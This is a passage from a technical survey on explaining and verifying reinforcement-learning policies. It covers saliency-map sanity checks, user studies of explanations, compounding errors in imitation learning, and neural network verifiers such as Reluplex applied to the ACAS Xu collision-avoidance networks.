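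Another problem is that the test favours noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that, under mild conditions, uncorrelated random maps get the best expected score on a standard measure of image similarity, although they explain nothing. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer, trained or random, can respond to it, so the patch's score should stay low. When they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the high-scoring parts affected the output most, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. The randomisation test can still identify a map that does not depend on the network, but it is a poor way to choose between methods whose maps do.

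All these experiments used classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomisation test on policies for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each and five methods that alter the input. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the weights of the output layer than a simpler method that covers up patches. A likely reason is that its score adds up squared changes over all the outputs. If Δh is the change in the last hidden layer and W is the matrix of output weights, the score is

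½ ‖W Δh‖²

If the entries of W are independent and random, with mean zero and equal variance, this score is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖². Pixels that disturb the hidden layer then get high scores regardless of what the output layer has learned. Huber and colleagues also tried a variant that scores only the chosen action.

Huber and colleagues' other test measures faithfulness more directly. It starts with a frame of black or random pixels and uncovers the real frame 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for the chosen action should recover quickly. The methods' results depended a lot on whether the test tracked the action's Q-value or its advantage over the alternatives. A map that is a good guide to how promising the agent's situation is can therefore be a poor guide to why it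 chose one move over another.

### Altered games

A faithful saliency map can still mislead, because people infer much more from it than which pixels were influential. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about game-playing agents, with 46 such claims in total. The researchers treated the highlighted regions as the agent's focus of attention in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3. The other 43 include the conclusion that a Pong agent was exploiting a predictable opponent.

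Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Others led to good experiments. In one of the three cases with further evidence, saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions. The researchers added a pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

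Atrey and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on the games Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the positions of objects. The game then draws the frame itself, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring and masking create. For each altered state, they computed gradient, blurring and object-removal maps.

In Breakout, players can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball to the top layers. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should remain salient when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, Atrey and colleagues found that its saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency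 pattern still did not reappear. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so the map was not good evidence that the agent had a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

The second case concerns the score display in Amidar, a game in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The display was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues interfered with the number in four ways:

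- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changed the reward that the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the display stayed close to what it was in the normal game. With object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Even so, the correlations are weak. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but it changed little between when the agent was doing well and when it was doing badly.

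In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the object-removal maps showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency for the five enemies. The blurring maps showed a weak one (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32), with closer enemies somewhat more salient during normal play. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the relation disappeared for four of the five and was only −0.13 for the other. Distance therefore probably did not cause the enemies' saliency.

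These results come from one training algorithm and two games, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead in general. The inference from the maps to explanations of behaviour failed, but the maps themselves may have been computed correctly. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Beylier and colleagues used them in that way. In Breakout, the bricks had far more relevance for their DQN and QR-DQN agents than for those trained with A2C and PPO, which suggests that changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more. To find out, they recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward over 10 episodes:

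Δr = (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered

Δr fell towards −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. In the normal game, QR-DQN scored about 400, the same as A2C and PPO, so its weakness would not have been apparent from the score alone.

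The same approach exposed a flaw in how one group of Pong agents had learned. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that earned no reward, and the agents continued to give it some relevance. In 100 controlled trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents mostly chased the ball with more relevance but sometimes chased the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

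In a third experiment, a simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. The agents relied more on the arm's sensed position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance, but they also performed much worse on this harder task.

This is the best evidence that saliency scores can help predict behaviour over whole episodes. Gathering it required many agents, a fixed set of frames and a behavioural test for each prediction. The experimenters also had to decide in advance which objects to label and what to change, so they could miss a weakness involving an unlabelled feature.

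### Naming an agent's goal

The experiments above tested agents, whereas *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people. The study trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and were asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

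Each participant answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training. The second listed the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps. The third described the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA, the method that discounts effects on other actions.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
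|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the videos beat guessing for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that hunted ghosts. Predicted rewards did well only for the goal of losing a life, with 50.5% accuracy, and were close to guessing for the other three. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs.

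With 400 answers for each explanation, the saliency maps' 22.5% accuracy is not clearly different from the 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, 67 participants got at least one of their four saliency questions right, and about 68 would have done so by guessing. But the wrong answers were not spread evenly, and for each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. For example, participants most often thought that the agent trained to lose lives was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network finds the same things important as they would.

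Participants' ratings of their understanding did not reliably reflect how much they had learned. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as that of the videos, but their accuracy with the descriptions was 24 points lower. They rated predicted rewards lowest, although their accuracy with them was second-highest. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only about 24% of those 188 answers were right. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier user studies, with other explanations and tasks, that also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

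SARFA explains one move and was not designed to reveal a goal. A map can be entirely accurate about one move and still fit several goals, so there is good reason not to treat the result as a test of faithfulness. But an engineer debugging a policy often needs to know the policy's goal, and people who saw these maps thought they could identify it. The study also had weaknesses. Some participants found the instructions confusing, there were no attention checks during the questions, and the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals.

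### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations did much better in a study where people had to find out why an agent had failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They add a reverse model, which predicts the earlier state from a later state and the action that led to it. A user names the action the agent should have taken. The world model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen it. Comparing this picture with the real situation can show what was missing or out of place.

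In one experiment, agents had to make coffee in a small game world from odd recipes, such as one that used lava. The experimenters changed the world differently in each of four scenarios, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. They randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from the run, but the 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, with four options for each, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

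| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Every difference was statistically significant. People with the explanation also reported a lower mental workload and took no longer, averaging about 3.6 minutes per scenario compared with 3.7. They were more satisfied and expressed more trust in the agent, even though they had just watched it fail four times.

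The gain in accuracy is large, and the task resembles real debugging. But the agents were unusually easy to diagnose, because Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single unchanging world so that any alteration would confuse it. A picture of what such an agent expects is likely to resemble its training world, so an ordinary snapshot from training, which the control group did not have, might have helped participants just as much. Participants also knew that something had gone wrong and had to find the cause, rather than predict a failure.

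### Predicting whole runs

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) did ask about the future. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaced some of its actions with harmful ones. Only some versions of the agent had a safety mechanism. The local explanation gave the expected reward and the expected cost of safety violations at selected states. The global explanation was a graph in which each node stands for a group of similar states and the arrows show actions and how likely they are to lead to each next group. xSRL combined the two explanations by adding the local values to the graph.

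Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people and asked them what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For agents without a safety mechanism, average accuracy over the three questions was 48.1% with the local explanation and 60.4% with the graph, with or without the two numbers. For agents with a safety mechanism, it was 68.9% with the local explanation, 73.7% with the graph alone and 77.4% with the graph and the two numbers combined. Seeing how states connect helped more when the agent had no safety mechanism.

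This is only partial evidence about prediction, because the averages combine the question about success with the other two questions. Participants had also watched videos of the agent succeeding and failing. When participants given the local explanation had to pick the safer of two agents, 40% chose correctly for one safety mechanism and 93% for another, with 30 people in each group.

Shefin and colleagues also tested the graph's faithfulness by checking how often it predicted the agent's actual action. It was right 63.4% of the time for the original agent without attacks and 42.8% with them, but only 32% to 34% for the three agents with safety mechanisms. Yet people answered questions about those three agents best. People can therefore do well on questions about an explanation that gets most individual actions wrong, perhaps because the questions concern broader features of behaviour.

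Another approach is to explain a whole trajectory instead of a state. A common measure of how much a decision matters is the gap between the best and worst available Q-values:

ΔQ(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A large gap means that a bad choice at s would be costly. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the product over the trajectory τ:

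I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ_{s∈τ} ΔQ(s) · |V(s) / V(s_final)|

Here |τ| is the number of steps and V(s_final) is the value of the goal state. They used this score to rank runs recorded throughout training, both good and bad. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Ranking by ΔQ alone picked runs with an average reward of 117 that all ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up to a target height, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

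Clifford F and colleagues explain the best run by going back to each of its states, forcing the agent to take a different action, and letting the policy continue from there. In LunarLander, every alternative earned less than the original run. When they started from the run that ΔQ alone had ranked highest, some alternatives earned more. This method answers "why this path and not another?" by showing what each action leads to in the simulator, which no saliency map does.

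They did not test whether the comparison helps people, and they report that it is less informative for fully trained agents, whose runs are nearly all alike. The ranking is also designed to find good runs, but an engineer who wants to know whether the spacecraft can crash needs to see the bad ones. In addition, the ranking can only include recorded runs.

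## Why do facts about single steps not bound a trajectory?

Even a faithful and well-understood local explanation does not settle whether the closed loop is safe. In the one-dimensional example, the policy returns the same action at x = 1.5 and at x = 2.5, and all the scores worked out above for these two states match as well. But the trajectories that start there have opposite fates:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
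|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.28 | 1.136 | 0.963 | 0.252 |
| From 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.72 | 2.864 | 3.037 | 5.096 |

Whenever x is above 1, the policy pushes with −0.4 and the plant's equation becomes

x(t+1) − 2 = 1.2 (x(t) − 2)

so the distance from 2 grows by a fifth at each step. Starting at 2.5, the state follows 2 + 0.5·1.2ᵗ and breaks the limit |x| ≤ 5 at step 10. Starting at 1.5, it moves away from 2 in the other direction, drops below 1 at step 4, and from then on shrinks towards 0.

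The dividing line is at 0.4/(1.2 − 1) = 2, where a push of 0.4 exactly cancels the plant's growth. The 1.2 is the plant's growth factor. If it were 1.4, the line would be at 1, and the trajectory from 1.5 would break the limit at step 7. If it were 0.9, both trajectories would go to 0. The policy and its explanations are the same in all these cases, so even someone who completely understood the network's weights couldn't tell from them whether a trajectory would stay within the limit.

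An engineer who knows the plant can combine that knowledge with the explanation to work out that state 1.5 leads to 1.4. To predict the state after that, she needs the action at 1.4, but the explanation was computed at 1.5.

### What attributions leave open about nearby states

It is natural to hope that the scores at one state at least indicate how the policy acts close by. For a large family of methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this hope has no general basis. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties, both defined relative to a baseline μ, which is a distribution of reference inputs or a single one:

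- A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. For Shapley values this is the efficiency condition.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem treats reading an explanation as a statistical test. Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways in which the output might depend on feature j within a distance δ of its present value. For example, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁. A user sees the scores and must decide which description fits. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models that follow g₀, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all those that follow g₁. For every rule that the user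 might apply to the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin achieves ½ + ½, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously over an interval somewhat wider than the neighbourhood, and the baseline must put some probability on the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near x and continue as simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

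The one-dimensional policy shows why the theorem is true. Let the reference value be 0. There is only one feature, so completeness forces its score at x = 0.5 to be u(0.5) − u(0) = −0.2. But other policies pass through the same two points:

| x | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action of the original policy | 0 | −0.16 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Action of an altered policy | 0 | −0.24 | −0.2 | −0.16 |

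Both policies have a score of −0.2 at x = 0.5. As x increases from there, the original policy pushes back harder and the altered one pushes back less. Similarly, in the general proof, completeness ties the score to the model's output far from x, so one can choose any behaviour near x and then adjust the function farther away to produce any chosen score. Two models with opposite behaviour near x can therefore have the same score, and a user who sees only the score must treat them alike. In the table, knowing the action at 0.5 doesn't help tell the two policies apart either.

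This worst-case result shows that the method fails on some models in the class, but not how often it fails on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the datasets with a few named features, but on images every method was close to guessing. These networks were classifiers and regression models, so the figures don't apply directly to policies.

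The theorem does not cover several cases. All the common methods describe linear models correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, and it would distinguish the two policies in the table (−0.4 against 0.4). The Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues compute by averaging over matching visited states are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since they can give a score to a feature that the network ignores. A user can also run the network at many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test of whether any of 10 features can change the output by more than 1% when the features move by 5%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the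 number of features.

### How small errors grow

Now suppose that someone does know the policy's behaviour nearby, up to a small error. Write F for one step of an ideal closed loop, so that x*(t+1) = F(x*(t)). The real loop makes an additional error e(t) at each step, because the network only approximates the intended policy, or because a sensor is wrong:

x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ ε.

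Let L be the gain of the closed loop, meaning that one step never makes two states more than L times as far apart as they were. If d(t) is the distance between the real and the ideal state, then

d(t+1) ≤ L d(t) + ε.

Both trajectories start at the same state, so d(0) = 0, d(1) ≤ ε and d(2) ≤ Lε + ε. After T steps,

d(T) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε (L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L = 1, the sum is Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound is about 1.87 for L = 1.2, 0.2 for L = 1, and about 0.05 for L = 0.8.

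The one-dimensional loop has a gain of 0.8 between −1 and 1, where the policy responds to x, and 1.2 outside, where the action is at its limit. The larger bound is exact there. Without errors, a state that starts at x = 2 stays there. If each step adds an error of 0.01, the state reaches 3.87 after 20 steps and exceeds the state limit at step 23.

The bound depends heavily on how one obtains L. The simplest way is to combine separate facts about the plant and the policy. The plant multiplies differences in the state by 1.2 and passes on differences in the action unchanged, and the policy's output changes at most 0.4 times as fast as x. The gain is therefore at most 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which gives a bound of about 201 after 20 steps. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it ignores the direction of the policy's response, which opposes the plant's growth and never adds to it.

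### Errors in copying an expert

Researchers have studied this growth most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations, often those of a person steering a robot. The training data come only from states the expert visited, so the policy's first mistake may take it to a state outside that data, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Suppose the learned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's own states, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps the chances of a mistake add up to Tε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps, so

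J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, T²ε is 10, whereas mistakes that did not affect later steps would number only 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which quadratic growth really occurs. Its formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for these values.

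The T² bound counts exact disagreements, which makes sense for a choice between left and right but not for a torque, because a learned torque will almost never exactly equal the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a class of smooth functions that a learner can approximate to within 1/n from n examples. The learner's expected rate of exact disagreement is still 1, so ε = 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

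They also show that the true growth can be exponential, even if the plant damps disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control. Their theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that acts on the current state and is either deterministic or has the same noise distribution in every state. For any such method, there is a problem on which the deployed policy's error is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. At T = 100, 1.05^T is about 131.

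The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Demonstrations look the same in both because they never move in one particular direction. The learner must still respond to a deviation in that direction with some strength a. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 + μ + a in one plant and by a − (1 − μ/4) in the other, where μ is a small positive constant. These factors are more than 2 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and the deviation grows exponentially in at least one plant whatever the learner does. In simulations of such a system, the deployed policy got worse during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

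Rounding actions to a finite set makes exact agreement possible again, but it introduces its own error at each step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) concludes that the resulting deviations can accumulate without limit unless the plant is stable enough by itself.

Robot policies often output a chunk of several actions and execute them all before observing again, which can slow the growth of errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, consider plants and policies that never amplify differences separately but can double an error at each step when combined. A one-step error can then grow in proportion to 2^T. If the policy executes k actions at a time and predicts all of them accurately, the factor falls to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 10, that is 121 instead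 of about a million. Acting at every step on an observation k steps old gives the same bound, which suggests that the benefit comes from using earlier states, where less error has built up. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a bound that does not grow with the horizon, provided that the plant damps errors without feedback and the chunks are long enough.

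Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that proviso on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly changing one action and measuring how the gap between the changed and unchanged runs developed. For 21% of the states in demonstrations of a lifting task, the gap clearly grew over 24 steps, and it clearly shrank for almost none. Over 8 steps it grew for 70% of them, because the gap usually opened quickly and then levelled off. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely made the gap shrink. The damping that the horizon-free bound requires was therefore rare, as was steady exponential growth, and a rate measured over a few steps predicted the longer run poorly.

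Copied policies also fail for reasons other than compounding errors. Lazzati and colleagues found that human demonstrators pause for several steps, for instance before pulling a drawer, and a policy that receives only the current state has no record of how long the pause has lasted. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors strongly affected the best chunk length only when there were few demonstrations.

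### Differentiating the whole trajectory

A defender of sensitivity methods might reply that they need not stop at one step. If the plant's equations are known, one can differentiate the final state with respect to the starting state. This answers the complaint that the plant is missing. By the chain rule,

dx(T)/dx(0) = F′(x(T−1)) · … · F′(x(1)) · F′(x(0)).

With several state variables, each factor is a Jacobian matrix. Zhang and colleagues write it as Aₜ + BₜKₜ, where Aₜ and Bₜ describe how the plant responds to small changes in the state and the action, respectively, and Kₜ describes how the policy responds to small changes in the state. They multiply these matrices to find the directions in which small pushes grow most. Adding noise while the expert acts gives the learner examples of how to recover in those directions.

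In the one-dimensional example, each factor is 1.2 or 0.8. Over ten steps, the product is 1.2⁴ · 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.54 starting from x = 1.5 and 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 starting from x = 2.5. The product therefore distinguishes the two states, which the policy's gradient could not do.

But the product describes only one trajectory and those extremely close to it. Starting at 1.9, the state stays above 1 for 12 steps and then shrinks towards 0. Over 60 steps the sensitivity is 1.2¹³ · 0.8⁴⁷, or about 0.0003. The trajectory from 2.1 breaks the limit at step 19, although extrapolating from the sensitivity at 1.9 gives a change of only about 0.00006 in the final state. The derivative at 1.9 is correct, but it can't be used to predict the trajectory from 2.1 because the two trajectories lie on opposite sides of 2.

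Turning such derivatives into a guarantee requires bounding the product for every starting state in the set. If its absolute value were at most M throughout an interval, trajectories starting in that interval would end at most M times as far apart as they began. Such a bound covers infinitely many trajectories, so computing derivatives along finitely many of them does not prove it. The derivatives are still useful for falsification, because they show which way to move the starting state to bring a trajectory closer to the unsafe set.

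### When one-step facts are enough

The one-step facts that do bound whole trajectories describe the plant and the policy together and hold at every state the trajectory can reach. Between −1 and 1, the one-dimensional loop has a gain of 0.8. If each step adds an error of at most 0.01, a state in that interval moves to one no further from 0 than 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81. The new state is still in the interval, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The deviation from the ideal trajectory therefore never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Certificates use the same kind of induction to prove safety for all time from one-step conditions.

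If the specification itself concerns only single steps, a step-wise proof about the network is also enough.

In imitation learning, the extra cost grows more slowly with the horizon T when mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues assume that a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is linear in T when u does not depend on T. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits, so measuring it on the expert's demonstrations isn't enough. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and retrains on all the data collected.

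For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the horizon. Suppose that the learned policy and the plant together shrink disturbances by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, up to an initial constant C, and that the policy's output changes at most K times as fast as the state. For costs that change no faster than the state and action, the extra cost is then at most

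C(2 + K)/(1 − ρ)

times the policy's one-step errors on the expert's states, added up over the run. With the values that hold between −1 and 1 in the one-dimensional example (C = 1, K = 0.4, ρ = 0.8), the factor is 12. Demonstrations alone cannot establish the condition on ρ, since the two plants in the proof above produce identical demonstrations and no smooth copy of the expert satisfies it in both.

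## How can a network's output be bounded over a whole set of states?

A derivative or an attribution describes the policy at one state, but a fact that bounds trajectories has to hold throughout a region. Neural network verifiers prove facts of this kind about the network alone. Their input is a verification query, which consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs that would violate the requirement:

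Is there an x in X such that f(x) is in Y?

An x that fits is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the network meets the requirement on all of X. X is usually a box, which gives each input a range, such as a sensor reading plus or minus its largest error. Linear inequalities usually describe Y. For example, a policy that takes the action with the highest score picks "forward" when its score is at least as high as the scores for "left" and "right". As Marzari and colleagues point out, engineers can give a trained policy to a general-purpose network verifier without modelling its environment.

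In the one-dimensional example, the action u would be −0.4x if it had no limit. One query is whether the limit ever changes the action by more than 0.25 for x between −1.5 and 1.5, that is, whether |u + 0.4x| can exceed 0.25. It cannot, because its largest value is 0.2, at x = ±1.5.

### Why the problem is hard

Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and we can search for a counterexample with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The example policy has two ReLUs and so four patterns. One is impossible, and the other three correspond to the three straight pieces of the clip. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

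Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method can avoid this difficulty on every network, unless a long list of other famous problems is easy too. They started from 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃:

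y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network computes "not c" as 1 − c and adds up the values of all n clauses. The verifier must then determine whether the output can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Verification is itself in NP, so it is NP-complete.

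In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof. One gap concerns inputs that are neither 0 (false) nor 1 (true). Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so 0.5 also meets the requirement. Requiring the sum to equal ε leaves only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

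NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, any verifier that always reaches an answer will be impractically slow on some networks. It may still be fast on networks people train in practice, and much of the research consists of finding out which networks can be verified quickly.

### Exact solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

One exact method turns the query into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, between −M⁻ and M⁺, and output y. Sälzer and Lange give the constraints:

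z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0
y ≤ M⁺(1 − δ), s ≤ M⁻δ, δ = 0 or 1

If δ = 0, then s must be 0 and y = z, so the ReLU is active. If δ = 1, then y must be 0 and the ReLU is inactive. In the example, the input z = 0.4x + 0.4 ranges from −0.2 to 1, so M⁻ = 0.2 and M⁺ = 1 for that ReLU. A standard optimisation program can then search over the values of δ.

The other exact method is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over logical choices with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, the program by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input implies, and corrects these mismatches as it goes. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after correcting the same ReLU five times. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others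 was active or inactive. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit each, Reluplex solved all eight, the optimisation program Gurobi solved three, and none of four general SMT solvers solved more than two.

Those queries concerned a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

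Reluplex proved in about 11 hours total that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex timed out on the remaining four. It also found a fault, an input for which one network's advice differed from the lookup table's.

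A counterexample can also show that the requirement was wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scored advisory for a distant, slow aircraft, but Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the violations turned out to be acceptable. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so it could not strictly guarantee that its proofs were sound.

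### Intervals

An exact solver has to reason about which ReLUs are active. Computing ranges through the network one layer at a time needs less computation, but can over-approximate the outputs. For example, if x is between −1.5 and 1.5, then 0.4x is between −0.6 and 0.6, and clipping limits the action to between −0.4 and 0.4, which in this case is the exact range.

Interval bounds are looser if we write the same policy with two ReLUs, as u = 0.4 − ReLU(0.4x + 0.4) + ReLU(0.4x − 0.4). The first ReLU is between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the method returns a range from −0.6 to 0.6. But an action of 0.6 is impossible, because the first ReLU is 0 only when x ≤ −1 and the second is 0.2 only when x = 1.5. The method ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. In a deep network, this loss of information occurs at every layer, and the final range can be too wide to prove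 anything.

The query about the limit on the action has the same problem. Intervals give u ≤ 0.4 and 0.4x ≤ 0.6, so they prove only that u + 0.4x ≤ 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection with x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and h, there are three cases:

- If h ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is z.
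- If l < 0 < h, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

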